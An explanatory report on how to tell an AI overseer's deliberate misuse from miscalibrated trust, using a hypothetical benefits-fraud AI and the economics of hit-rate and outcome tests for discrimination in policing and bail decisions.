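# Telling deliberate misuse from miscalibrated trust when humans oversee AI recommendations

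## How an overseer's aims and beliefs produce a decision

In human oversight of AI, a person supervises an AI system and can change or stop what it does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Often the system makes a recommendation, and a person, here called the overseer, sees it and makes the final decision. Some American judges, for example, see a computed risk score before deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

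Overseers can also make things worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs to reduce risk: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Its example of bad intentions is a racist overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overwrites the system's output wherever people of colour rank highly. An overseer with decent intentions but poor knowledge of the system could reject many of the same applicants, so it may be hard to tell from the list of rejections which overseer made it.

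The remedy for a bad decision depends on whether the overseer's beliefs or aims caused it. An overseer with wrong beliefs needs information, training or a better AI. One with bad aims may already know the AI's error rates, so the employer has to sanction or remove them. An employer that confuses the two may punish an honest overseer who was badly briefed, or respond to deliberate misuse with training.

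Legal scholarship on AI oversight makes a related distinction between overseers who lack competence, meaning the skill or training to judge the system's output, and overseers who have harmful incentives. Overseers with harmful incentives may be short of time, bored, or motivated by money and self-interest, like an auditor who wants a client to rehire them next year. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. If a regulator rotates auditors to keep clients from gaining influence over them, each auditor has less time to learn the system. This distinction doesn't quite match the one between beliefs and aims, because an overseer with forty seconds per case has a bad incentive but may not wish anyone harm.

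Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, mostly in hiring, lending, policing and court decisions that didn't involve AI. They ask whether an employer who turns away members of one group dislikes them or holds some belief about them. The Computing Community Consortium's workshop report *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) gives the same practical reason for asking, which is that the source of discrimination informs the policy response.

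### The benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads each claim and flags some as likely fraud. An overseer looks at the claim and any flag, then either pays the claim or freezes it. Investigators examine only the frozen claims, so the office learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if the overseer froze it.

Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent. The AI flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and also, wrongly, 20% of the honest ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent:

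P(fraud | flag) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. The AI flags 80 of the fraudulent claims and 180 of the 900 honest ones, so 80 of its 260 flags are correct. More than two-thirds of the flags fall on honest people, even though the AI catches most of the fraud, because honest claims are so much more numerous.

Suppose a second overseer thinks that the AI wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims. They expect 45 false alarms per thousand claims instead of 180, and so believe that 80 flags in 125, or 64%, are right. Both overseers want the same thing, and both freeze a claim if they think the chance of fraud is at least 50%. The first pays the flagged claims, overriding the AI each time. The second freezes all of them, and 180 honest people in every thousand claimants go without their money.

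The second overseer has miscalibrated trust, a wrong belief about how reliable the AI's recommendations are, in general or for some kinds of case. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally defines this as the gap between the AI's true probability of success and the worker's estimate of it. Overestimating that probability can lead to over-reliance, and underestimating it can lead to under-reliance. A single success rate is a bit coarse for the benefits office. The AI there is right about 80% of honest claims and 80% of fraudulent ones. An overseer who knows this might still conclude that a flagged claim is 80% likely to be fraudulent, forgetting how rare fraud is. Judges make this sort of mistake in experiments with written cases, according to the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*.

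Some direct evidence links beliefs about an AI to departures from its advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting deception, a task similar to detecting fraud. Participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI tended to deviate further from its predictions (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who thought the average human was better than the AI (0.29). These correlations are modest and do not establish the direction of causation, because people who disagreed with the AI for some other reason might well have rated it lower as a result.

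The second overseer expects 64% of frozen claims to prove fraudulent, but only 31% will. This share of acted-on cases in which the suspicion proves true is called the hit rate. The gap between the expected and actual hit rates should become obvious, and the overseer may learn from it, if someone passes on the investigators' findings. An overseer who trusts the AI too little has less chance to learn, because paying every flagged claim produces no findings. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper from 2026, workers' misperceptions of what an AI can do never fully disappear with experience.

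### Where the threshold comes from

The 50% in the example is the threshold probability of fraud at which the overseer switches from paying to freezing. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) derives such a rule for judges who decide on detention before trial. No AI is involved in that setting, but the derivation applies directly here.

Let *a* be the cost, in the overseer's own eyes, of paying a fraudulent claim. Let *b* be the cost of freezing an honest one, and *c* the satisfaction of freezing a fraudulent one. Paying an honest claim counts as zero. If the overseer thinks the probability of fraud is *q*, then freezing is worth *qc* − (1 − *q*)*b* on average and paying is worth −*qa*. Freezing is at least as good when

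*q* ≥ *b* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, it is 3/6, or 50%. A claim with exactly that probability of fraud is a marginal case, meaning the overseer is indifferent between the two decisions. An overseer who minds much less about freezing honest people's money, with *b* = 1, has a threshold of 1/4, or 25%. That overseer will freeze a flagged claim even knowing that it has only a 31% chance of being fraudulent.

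So aims affect the decision through the threshold, and beliefs affect it through *q*. Beliefs also depend on private information, which is anything the overseer knows about a case that the AI, the analyst or both do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a defendant's remorse, which a judge sees but a risk score leaves out. In the benefits office, it might be a phone call in which the claimant explained a discrepancy in the paperwork. An override based on that call could be a very good decision, even though it looks arbitrary in the files.

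A low threshold is not misconduct in itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret differences in judges' leniency as preferences for one type of error over another. Strict judges accept jailing more people who would have done nothing wrong, while lenient judges accept more crime by people they release. They describe the choice of a cutoff for classifying people as high or low risk as a normative question, which data cannot settle. Likewise, an overseer's threshold in the benefits office can be too low only after somebody with the authority has decided how bad it is to freeze an honest claim.

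### Three ways to treat groups differently

Suppose an overseer at the office freezes flagged claims from people in the south of a city but pays those from people in the north. Economists distinguish three explanations for this difference.

The first is taste-based discrimination, in which an overseer applies a different threshold to a group because of a preference for or against it. This overseer knows that a flag means a 31% chance of fraud in both districts but uses a threshold of 50% for the north and 25% for the south.

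Accurate statistical discrimination means treating groups differently because of correct beliefs about how they differ in the relevant outcome. Suppose 30% of southern claims and 10% of northern claims are fraudulent, and the AI's error rates are the same in both places. A flagged southern claim then has a 63% chance of being fraudulent, and applying a 50% threshold to everybody produces the pattern. The accuracy of the belief does not excuse the practice, since an honest southern claimant still waits for money because of what other southerners did. CCC notes that US law permits some forms of statistical discrimination, with the burden of proof on the decision maker.

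In the third case, the overseer uses 50% for everybody but wrongly believes that 30% of southern claims are fraudulent, when the true figure is 10% in both districts. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, which means treating groups differently because of wrong beliefs about them or about the evidence on them. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) model it in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* for employers who judge workers from a noisy signal such as a test. An employer can be wrong about a group's average productivity, how widely its members vary, or how informative the test is for that group. An overseer in the benefits office can make the last kind of error too, and may believe that the AI makes fewer false accusations in the south than it does.

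All three overseers freeze exactly the same claims, which is why they are hard to tell apart, but they would respond differently to correct information. Bohren and colleagues suggest providing it as a remedy for the third overseer, but the first already has it.

### How misuse and trust fit these categories

Deliberate misuse means harmful decisions that come from the overseer's aims and would persist even if the overseer's beliefs were correct. Taste-based discrimination is the clearest case. Miscalibrated trust is similar to inaccurate statistical discrimination, and is the same thing when the overseer misjudges the AI's reliability for one particular group. Accurate statistical discrimination fits neither category. The overseer's trust matches the AI's actual reliability, so anyone who objects to the result has to object to the decision rule.

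"Misuse" has another meaning in older research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley, whose terms many human-factors researchers adopted, use it for overreliance on automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes it as something people do inadvertently. In those terms, the well-meaning overseer who freezes too many claims is misusing the AI. In this report, that overseer has miscalibrated trust, and "misuse" always appears as "deliberate misuse". That phrase describes what drives the decisions, and whether a court would find intent is a separate legal question.

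The economists' categories match these two labels only loosely. Misuse need not involve treating groups differently. An overseer might take bribes to pay flagged claims, or freeze doubtful ones to earn a bonus for fraud prevention. Comparing north and south would probably miss both. Miscalibrated trust need not involve group differences either, as in the first example, where the overseer was too quick to believe every flag.

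Other motives fit neither label. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone because they doubt they could justify changing it. For example, an overseer might know that the chance of fraud is 31% and agree that the threshold for freezing a claim should be 50%, but freeze the claim anyway because paying it means filling in a form and perhaps taking the blame later. Training would not change this decision, because the overseer's beliefs are already correct. But the overseer also has no wish to harm claimants and gains nothing from the harm except less work. Abolishing the form might do more good than training or dismissing the overseer.

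Laziness is similar. It is reasonable to pay less attention to a system that has worked reliably for a long time, but this can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues are undecided whether to class that as a failure of self-control or of intentions. They also mention people who overwrite outputs to feel needed, which is deliberate but hardly malicious.

Aims can also shape beliefs. Bohren and colleagues observe that a person may form wrong beliefs about a group because of hostility towards it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that ideology can distort how judges evaluate evidence. An overseer who dislikes southerners and sincerely thinks most of them are cheats has both a hostile aim and a mistaken belief.

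### What the office's records leave out

The overseers' own decisions determine part of the data available for telling them apart. Freezing a claim triggers an investigation, but if an overseer pays it, nobody ever learns whether it was fraudulent. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants fail to appear only if a judge releases them. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it at a microlending company, which had repayment data only for the loans that its officers approved. In both settings the lenient decision reveals the outcome, whereas in the benefits office the harsh one does. The office can therefore count the honest claimants whose claims it froze, but not the fraudsters it paid.

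The office also cannot fill the gap by assuming that paid claims resemble frozen claims with the same flag. If overseers act on private information, such as that phone call, the two groups differ in ways that the records do not show.

It helps a great deal if the office assigns claims to overseers quasi-randomly, meaning in a way unrelated to the claims' characteristics. Each overseer then gets a comparable mix, so large differences in how often they freeze claims must come from the overseers themselves. Chyn and colleagues recount a 1932 study of New Jersey trial judges in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to that courtroom and the most lenient 33.6%. The comparison fails if some overseers specialise, for example if the office sends its most suspicious-looking claims to its most experienced staff.

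Even a perfect lottery leaves a question of identification, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates this from statistical inference, which is drawing conclusions from a limited sample. If a study is too small, the office can wait for more claims. But suppose one overseer freezes twice as many claims as a colleague with the same mix of cases. In the model of Chyn and colleagues, examiners can differ in their preferences or in their information, and either difference could produce that gap. With another million claims, the office could measure the gap more precisely, but it still couldn't tell whether preferences or information caused it.

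## Hit-rate tests and the problem of averages

The office knows how often each overseer freezes claims and what their hit rate is. In work that began with a 1957 book, the economist Gary Becker argued that results like these can expose a double standard.

The simpler approach, called a benchmark test, compares how often an overseer freezes claims from each district. If the overseer freezes 20% of southern claims and 10% of northern ones, the cause might be hostility, or southern claims might look more suspicious on paper. The analyst rarely has everything the overseer saw. Becker's outcome test instead compares how the decisions turned out. If frozen southern claims prove fraudulent less often than frozen northern ones, the overseer seems to have accepted weaker evidence against southerners. For a favourable decision such as a loan, the inference is reversed. If a bank's minority borrowers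 repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank seems to have demanded more of minority applicants.

Strictly, the argument is about marginal cases. An overseer with one threshold for everybody freezes claims down to the same level of risk in both districts, so the least suspicious frozen claims from each should prove fraudulent equally often. The office can't tell which claims those were. It only has the hit rate, an average over all the frozen claims, including blatant frauds that any overseer would have frozen.

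### Vehicle searches in Maryland

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, gave a reason why the average might be good enough. They studied 1,590 police searches, made without AI, on Interstate 95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999. About 63% of the searched drivers were Black, although a 1996 study had put the Black share of motorists on that road at 18%. Yet searches turned up drugs at nearly the same rate for Black drivers (34%) as for white drivers (32%). They concluded that the difference in search rates between Black and white drivers was consistent with no prejudice. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which pointed to bias, but that figure came from just 97 searches.

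Their argument is that drivers respond to the police. A driver who carries drugs gains *u* if the police don't search the car and loses *j* if they do. If police search cars of that kind with probability *γ*, carrying drugs is worth (1 − *γ*)*u* − *γj* on average, which is zero when

*γ* = *u* / (*u* + *j*)

An officer will search a car if the chance of finding drugs is at least *t*, the cost of a search as a fraction of the value of an arrest. If drivers of some kind carry drugs more often than *t*, officers search all of them, and those drivers stop carrying because it is no longer worthwhile. If they carry drugs less often than *t*, officers don't search them, and carrying becomes worthwhile again. Behavior on both sides is stable only when every kind of driver carries drugs with probability *t*.

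Police may still search some groups more than others. If *u* = 1, they have to search 10% of cars to make carrying drugs unprofitable when *j* = 9, and 20% when *j* = 4. But the hit rate is *t* in both cases. All searched drivers are equally likely to be carrying drugs, so the average case is also a marginal case. An officer who minds searching Black drivers less has a lower *t* for them, and therefore a lower hit rate.

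The Maryland result depends a lot on which searches one counts. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) reproduced it for Interstate 95, but also added the state police's searches everywhere else in Maryland during the same years. With these included, the hit rates were 35% for white drivers, 29% for Black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. Interstate 95 had been the focus of a lawsuit over racial profiling, and Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour there in response.

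The conclusion also depends on the model. Knowles and colleagues note that their analysis would suggest bias against white drivers if police care only about large drug finds. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, allow for offenders whom police often fail to notice and for offences of differing severity. The same Maryland data are then consistent with either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice. Anwar and Fang (2005), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, object that if every kind of driver is equally likely to carry drugs, as the model implies, nothing an officer notices about a driver can help to predict drugs. Yet under police guidelines, officers are supposed to look for such signs. Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defend the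 model with further evidence from Maryland.

### Can claimants respond in the same way?

The equilibrium argument carries over to AI-assisted decisions only if the people subject to them can choose the outcome, know roughly how likely someone like them is to be caught, and adjust their behaviour in response. Organised fraudsters might do this, for example by using old bank accounts once they learn that the AI flags new ones. But most claimants have no idea whether the AI will flag them or what an overseer does with a flag, and an honest claimant who faces a high risk of a freeze cannot respond by committing less fraud. Medical patients have even less room to adjust, since they can't make a tumour less likely in response to a radiologist using AI to look for it.

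If an AI's flags help identify risky cases, that is evidence against the equilibrium. In the model, once people have responded, every case carries the same risk whatever features the overseer can see, including the AI's flag. In the benefits office, 31% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with about 3% of unflagged ones (20 in 740). If claimants had responded as they do in the model, the two rates would be equal and the office could switch the AI off.

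Knowles and colleagues also consider drivers who do not respond to the police. The probability of guilt then rises with how suspicious a driver looks, and only marginal cases reveal an officer's threshold. To find out which model applies, they suggest checking whether the probability of guilt is flat or rising across the characteristics officers see. An office whose AI produces numerical scores could plot the share of frozen claims that prove fraudulent against the score. A rising line would mean that the office cannot use average hit rates in place of thresholds. A flat line would be harder to interpret, because the overseer may have frozen low-scoring claims only when private information made them look suspicious.

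### Unequal hit rates from equal treatment

Let two groups of claimants, A and B, face the same 50% threshold. All of A's frozen claims carry a 60% risk of fraud. Half of B's carry a 60% risk and the other half carry 90%. The hit rates are:

- A: 60%
- B: (0.5 × 60%) + (0.5 × 90%) = 75%

The overseer applied one rule to everybody, but the outcome test still points to bias against A because A's lower hit rate looks like a lower standard of evidence. B's hit rate is higher only because of claims far above the threshold. This problem is called inframarginality, and it means that average outcomes can differ between groups even when both face the same threshold.

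The test can also hide real bias. If the overseer lowers the threshold for B to 40%, a third of B's frozen claims might have a 40% risk, a third 60% and a third 90%. B's hit rate then falls to 63%, which is still above A's, so the test still indicates bias against A even though the overseer is now harsher on B.

An AI could easily create this pattern. If the office has long, detailed records on B and thin ones on A, the AI can pick out B's near-certain frauds while A's scores bunch together in the middle. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes similar mechanisms in policing. One group may be better at concealing crime, or innocent members of a group that expects discrimination may act nervously when police stop them, making them harder to tell from the guilty.

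### Comparing groups of officers

Anwar and Fang rank officers of different races by how readily they search drivers of each race, which avoids measuring thresholds. If white officers search white drivers more readily than Black officers do only because they mind the trouble of a search less, they should also search Black drivers more readily than Black officers do. If the ranking flips with the driver's race, at least one group of officers must be prejudiced.

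They applied this to 906,339 stops and 8,976 searches by the Florida Highway Patrol, again without AI:

| Officers | White drivers: search rate, hit rate | Black drivers: search rate, hit rate | Hispanic drivers: search rate, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96%, 24.3% | 1.74%, 19.9% | 1.61%, 8.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.76%, 26.0% | 1.21%, 20.8% | 0.99%, 14.3% |
| Black | 0.27%, 39.4% | 0.35%, 26.0% | 0.28%, 21.0% |

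Whatever the driver's race, white officers searched most often and had the lowest hit rates, while Black officers searched least often and had the highest. Because these rankings held for every group of drivers, Anwar and Fang could not reject the hypothesis of no relative prejudice. The test of Knowles and colleagues would have indicated bias in the same data, because the overall hit rates were 25% for white drivers, 21% for Black drivers and 12% for Hispanic drivers.

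This is rather weak reassurance, because the comparison can show only that one group of officers is more prejudiced than another. If all the groups share a prejudice, the ranking may never change. Mason, an economist at Florida State University, applied a different test to Florida Highway Patrol data and found evidence that every group of officers was biased against Black men and Latino drivers.

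A benefits office could compare two teams of overseers. If one team freezes more northern claims than the other but fewer southern ones, the teams disagree about how to treat the districts. This pattern can indicate prejudice only if both teams receive comparable claims and the same information. Anwar and Fang had to reweight their data because Florida assigned officers of different races to different places and shifts. The office would also have to rule out a difference in beliefs, since a team that overestimates the AI's accuracy in the south could produce the same pattern without any hostility.

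### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the thresholds themselves, which requires more than a group's search rate and hit rate. In their illustration, police search 71% of "red" drivers with a 39% hit rate, and 64% of "blue" drivers with a 44% hit rate. Those figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be bias against red drivers. If the blue drivers' risks are more spread out, the same figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers equally well, which would be bias against blue drivers.

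Their threshold test therefore makes assumptions about the spread. It treats each stopped driver's risk as a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with one parameter for the average risk and one for the spread. It also assumes that officers search whenever the risk passes the threshold their department applies to the driver's race. Each race in each department then has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed numbers, so four races and 100 departments give 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations.

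To reduce the number of unknowns to 606, Simoiu and colleagues build both the average and the spread of risk from one effect for race and one for the department. The difference in average risk between Black and white drivers is then the same in every department, when measured on a suitable scale.

Simoiu and colleagues fitted the model to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. The estimated thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In the city of Raleigh, searches of Black drivers had a higher hit rate than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. But the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), which suggested bias against Black drivers. As a check, they replaced race with the day of the week and with the season,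 and the estimated thresholds differed little, as they should.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model. The thresholds are also hard to interpret, because officers might reasonably search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and the North Carolina records don't include what they suspected. An overseer might likewise freeze a very large claim on weaker evidence than a small one. If southern claims tend to be larger, the estimated thresholds would differ by district even though the overseer cares only about the size of the claim. Canay points out in his lecture slides, *Outcome Tests*, that Knowles and colleagues and Anwar and Fang also assume that race is the only thing about the driver that affects an officer's threshold.

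### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel propose a robust outcome test that needs no model of this kind. It indicates discrimination only if the benchmark test and the outcome test agree. For frozen claims, the overseer must freeze one group's claims more often, and that group's frozen claims must prove fraudulent less often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

The test is reliable if the groups' risks satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio condition. This condition holds when the share of B's claims at each level of risk, divided by the share of A's claims at that level, moves in only one direction as risk increases. Roughly, one group has to be riskier than the other across the whole scale.

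An overseer who is not biased against A sets A's threshold at least as high as B's. If A is the less risky group, the overseer will freeze its claims no more often than B's. If A is the riskier group, its frozen claims will prove fraudulent at least as often as B's. Raising A's threshold further strengthens both results, because the overseer then freezes fewer of A's claims and has stronger evidence for each freeze. So an overseer who is not biased against A cannot produce both signs of bias against A at once.

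The earlier example, with its hit rates of 60% and 75%, shows the condition at work. Let every claim that the overseer pays carry a 5% risk, and consider two possible populations:

| Risk of fraud | Population 1: A | Population 1: B | Population 1: B ÷ A | Population 2: A | Population 2: B | Population 2: B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 80% | 90% | 1.13 |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
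| 90% | 0% | 10% | infinite | 0% | 5% | infinite |

In population 1, the ratio only rises. The overseer freezes 10% of A's claims and 20% of B's. A has the lower hit rate but also the lower freeze rate, so the test is rightly inconclusive. In population 2, the ratio falls and then rises. The overseer freezes 20% of A's claims and 10% of B's. A now has the lower hit rate and the higher freeze rate, so the test wrongly finds bias against A.

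Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data from lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops, and found that it roughly held in all four. The bail data are the closest to AI oversight, because the risk estimates came from COMPAS, a scoring system that American judges use in bail decisions. The checks are approximate, since some outcomes were missing and decision makers knew things that weren't in the data. In simulations based on these data, the test was nearly always right when it gave an answer.

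They then applied their test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. The test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, suggested that about a third of the agencies held white people to a lower standard of evidence than Black people, which would be surprising given most other research on American policing.

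An inconclusive result does not clear anybody, and it is more likely when the groups' average risks are far apart, because a biased overseer then has to move the threshold further before both signs appear. The condition is most doubtful where an AI is much better informed about one group than another. An overseer could help create that gap by never opening the documents that southern claimants send in, which would make honest and dishonest southerners look alike. Gaebler and Goel mention a similar practice, redlining, in which lenders ignored evidence of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

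### Followed and overridden recommendations

In the policing studies the decision belonged to the officer. In the benefits office the AI has already sorted the claims, so the hit rate reflects the AI's errors as well as the overseer's. If a flag counts as a recommendation to freeze and no flag as a recommendation to pay, there are four kinds of case:

| AI's recommendation | Overseer freezes | Overseer pays |
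|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Followed, outcome known | Overridden, outcome unknown |
| Pay | Overridden, outcome known | Followed, outcome unknown |

Suppose the north and south districts each send in 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the AI flags 80 of the fraudulent claims in each district. It also flags 180 honest claims in the south but 45 in the north. The overseer freezes every flagged claim, plus 20 unflagged claims from each district.

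| Frozen claims that proved fraudulent | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (recommendation followed) | 80 of 125 (64%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |
| Unflagged (recommendation overridden) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All frozen claims | 90 of 145 (62%) | 82 of 280 (29%) |

The gap in the bottom row comes almost entirely from the AI. If the overseer had never overridden anything, the pooled hit rates would have been 64% and 31%. The overseer's own choices, with hit rates of 50% and 10%, barely affect the total. If the AI had flagged 180 honest claims in both districts, the pooled hit rates would have been 32% and 29%, and the office would probably have noticed nothing.

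Each row also contains the data needed for the robust outcome test. Among unflagged claims, the overseer froze 2.3% in the north (20 of 875) and 2.7% in the south (20 of 740), and the southern hit rate was lower. Both differences suggest a lower standard of evidence for southerners, although 20 frozen claims per district is far too few to rely on. The overseer froze every flagged claim in both districts, so the test is inconclusive for those claims. The overseer could still be at fault there, because following a recommendation is also a choice, and they may know that flags are less reliable in the south.

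Favouritism is harder to catch because when an overseer pays flagged claims from friends in the north, the office never learns whether those claims were valid. It can compare only how often the overseer overrides flags in each district. In bail cases, the outcome is revealed only if the defendant is released, so a court can check overrides of a recommendation to detain but not overrides of a recommendation to release.

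The office can also test the AI separately. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) did this at LinkedIn in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*. One of the algorithms they studied notified members about newly posted jobs. They measured success by whether a member applied for the job and attracted a recruiter's attention. Among members with similar scores, men succeeded more often than women, so they concluded that the algorithm underrated men relative to women. They wanted to separate the algorithm's bias from its users' bias, but managed this only partly, because a recruiter's prejudice would affect the measure of success. The benefits office could similarly compare fraud rates between districts among claims with the same score. This works best if the overseer froze all of those claims, since otherwise the overseer's choices determine which outcomes the office sees.

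### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to describe this mixture. Direct discrimination is the effect of a person's group on the decision itself. Systemic discrimination arises when discrimination in other decisions has shaped the information the decision maker uses. Their 2022 version gives the example of discriminatory policing that leads to more criminal records in one racial group. An employer who applies the same rule about records to everyone will then treat equally qualified applicants differently.

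An AI's flag can have the same role as the criminal record. If investigators concentrated on the south for years, an AI trained on their findings might flag honest southerners more often. Suppose, as before, that the AI flags 20% of honest southern claims and 5% of honest northern ones. This time the overseer freezes every flagged southern claim but only 80% of flagged northern ones, regardless of whether they are honest, and pays all other claims. An honest southerner then has a 20% chance of a freeze and an honest northerner 4%, a gap of 16 percentage points.

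If the overseer were as strict with northern flags as with southern ones, the northern figure would be 5%, so 1 point of the gap is direct discrimination and the other 15 are systemic. If the overseer were instead as lenient with southern flags as with northern ones, the southern figure would fall to 16%, making 4 points direct and 12 systemic. The split depends on the baseline, but most of the gap comes through the AI either way.

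Direct discrimination is broader than deliberate misuse, since it includes any effect of the district on the overseer's decision, whether that effect comes from dislike or from a belief, right or wrong. The overseer may also have some influence over the systemic part. If the office retrains the AI on the results of frozen claims, one overseer's hostility can affect later flags, which colleagues then follow in good faith.

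### The data these tests need

For each claim, the office should record:

- the claimant's group
- the AI's recommendation and score as the overseer saw them, and the version of the AI
- the final decision and who made it
- the investigators' finding, if there was one

Becker's test uses only the group and the finding for each frozen claim. The robust outcome test also uses the number of claims the overseer paid in each group. For Anwar and Fang's comparison, the office has to know which team handled each claim and give the teams a similar mix of claims. The threshold test needs at least three groups and five offices for the observations to outnumber the unknowns, and it needs many cases in each. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied it only to places with at least 1,000 stops.

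None of these records fills the two cells with unknown outcomes. To fill them, the office would have to investigate a random sample of the claims it pays. The sample would show how many frauds the AI and the overseer both missed, and how often an override in a claimant's favour was right. It would also let the office estimate how many honest claimants each district has, which it needs to measure the gap between honest northerners and honest southerners.

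The findings have to be equally reliable for both groups. If investigators search southern files more thoroughly, they will find more fraud there, and the higher southern hit rate could hide an overseer's lower threshold for southern claims. So investigators should follow the same procedure for every claim and, where possible, not know which district it came from or whether the AI had flagged it.

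## Outcome tests on marginal cases

Average hit rates can mislead because they mix marginal cases with blatant ones. An office that assigns claims quasi-randomly can get closer to the margin by comparing a strict overseer with a lenient one. Suppose each handles 1,000 claims from each district:

| Claims frozen | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient overseer | 100, of which 55 fraudulent (55%) | 100, of which 62 fraudulent (62%) |
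| Strict overseer | 140, of which 73 fraudulent (52%) | 140, of which 74 fraudulent (53%) |
| Difference | 40, of which 18 fraudulent (45%) | 40, of which 12 fraudulent (30%) |

Each overseer has a higher hit rate in the south, so the ordinary outcome test suggests bias against northerners, but the bottom row suggests the opposite. The strict overseer froze 40 more claims in each district, and because the two overseers received comparable claims, those 40 are the kind that only a strict overseer freezes. Of these, 45% were fraudulent in the north but only 30% in the south. So near the margin, southerners had their claims frozen on weaker evidence than northerners did.

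The office doesn't need to know how many frauds the overseers missed, because the calculation uses only the frauds that investigators found. But the calculation does assume monotonicity, which means that within each district a stricter overseer would freeze every claim that a more lenient one would. Otherwise the 40 could be a net difference, with each overseer freezing some claims that the other wouldn't, and those claims might not be marginal for either of them. The method also works better with many overseers. If the next strictest freezes 101 claims rather than 140, the extra claim is very close to the threshold.

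### Bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applied this idea to 256,253 bail cases, in which judges made their own decisions without AI recommendations. The judges decide within a day or two of an arrest whether a defendant can go free until trial, usually after a hearing of a few minutes. Here the outcome can be observed only if the defendant is released, so the marginal cases are the extra defendants whom a slightly more lenient judge releases.

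Within a given court and period, cases go to judges almost at random. For each case, Arnold and colleagues measured the judge's leniency from that judge's other cases in the same year, separately for Black and white defendants. They then estimated how many extra rearrests came with each extra release. Their instrumental variables estimate is a weighted average over judges, with weights that the method determines. Their marginal treatment effects estimate produces a figure for each judge and weights all judges equally, but it needs more assumptions.

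In both versions, rearrest before the end of the case was over 20 percentage points more common among marginal white defendants than among marginal Black defendants. That suggests the judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. A comparison of average outcomes showed a 0.7-point gap in the other direction. The tests of Knowles and colleagues and of Anwar and Fang also showed no bias against Black defendants in the same data.

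Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Online Appendix* (2020) gives the estimates by city, here with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample | Cases | White minus Black, instrumental variables | White minus Black, marginal treatment effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 256,253 | 22.2 points (10.1) | 23.1 points (11.7) |
| Miami | 93,417 | 26.3 points (11.5) | 24.9 points (12.1) |
| Philadelphia | 162,836 | 4.5 points (18.3) | 7.8 points (19.4) |

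Even with a quarter of a million cases, the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points. Most of the evidence comes from Miami, where trial judges cover bail hearings on occasional weekends. Philadelphia has full-time bail judges, and its estimates are too imprecise to show much either way.

Arnold and colleagues think that inaccurate stereotypes explain the gap better than hostility does. They found more bias among inexperienced part-time judges, who are more likely to make prediction errors of any kind. They found bias among both white and Black judges, and none against Hispanic defendants. Black defendants were only 6% more likely than white defendants to be rearrested at all, but 50% more likely to be rearrested for a violent crime, which is the sort of difference that people tend to exaggerate. I'd treat this as suggestive at best

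The separate estimates for white and Black judges are very imprecise, and the estimate for Hispanic defendants has a standard error of 15 points.

### Why marginal outcomes may not reveal bias

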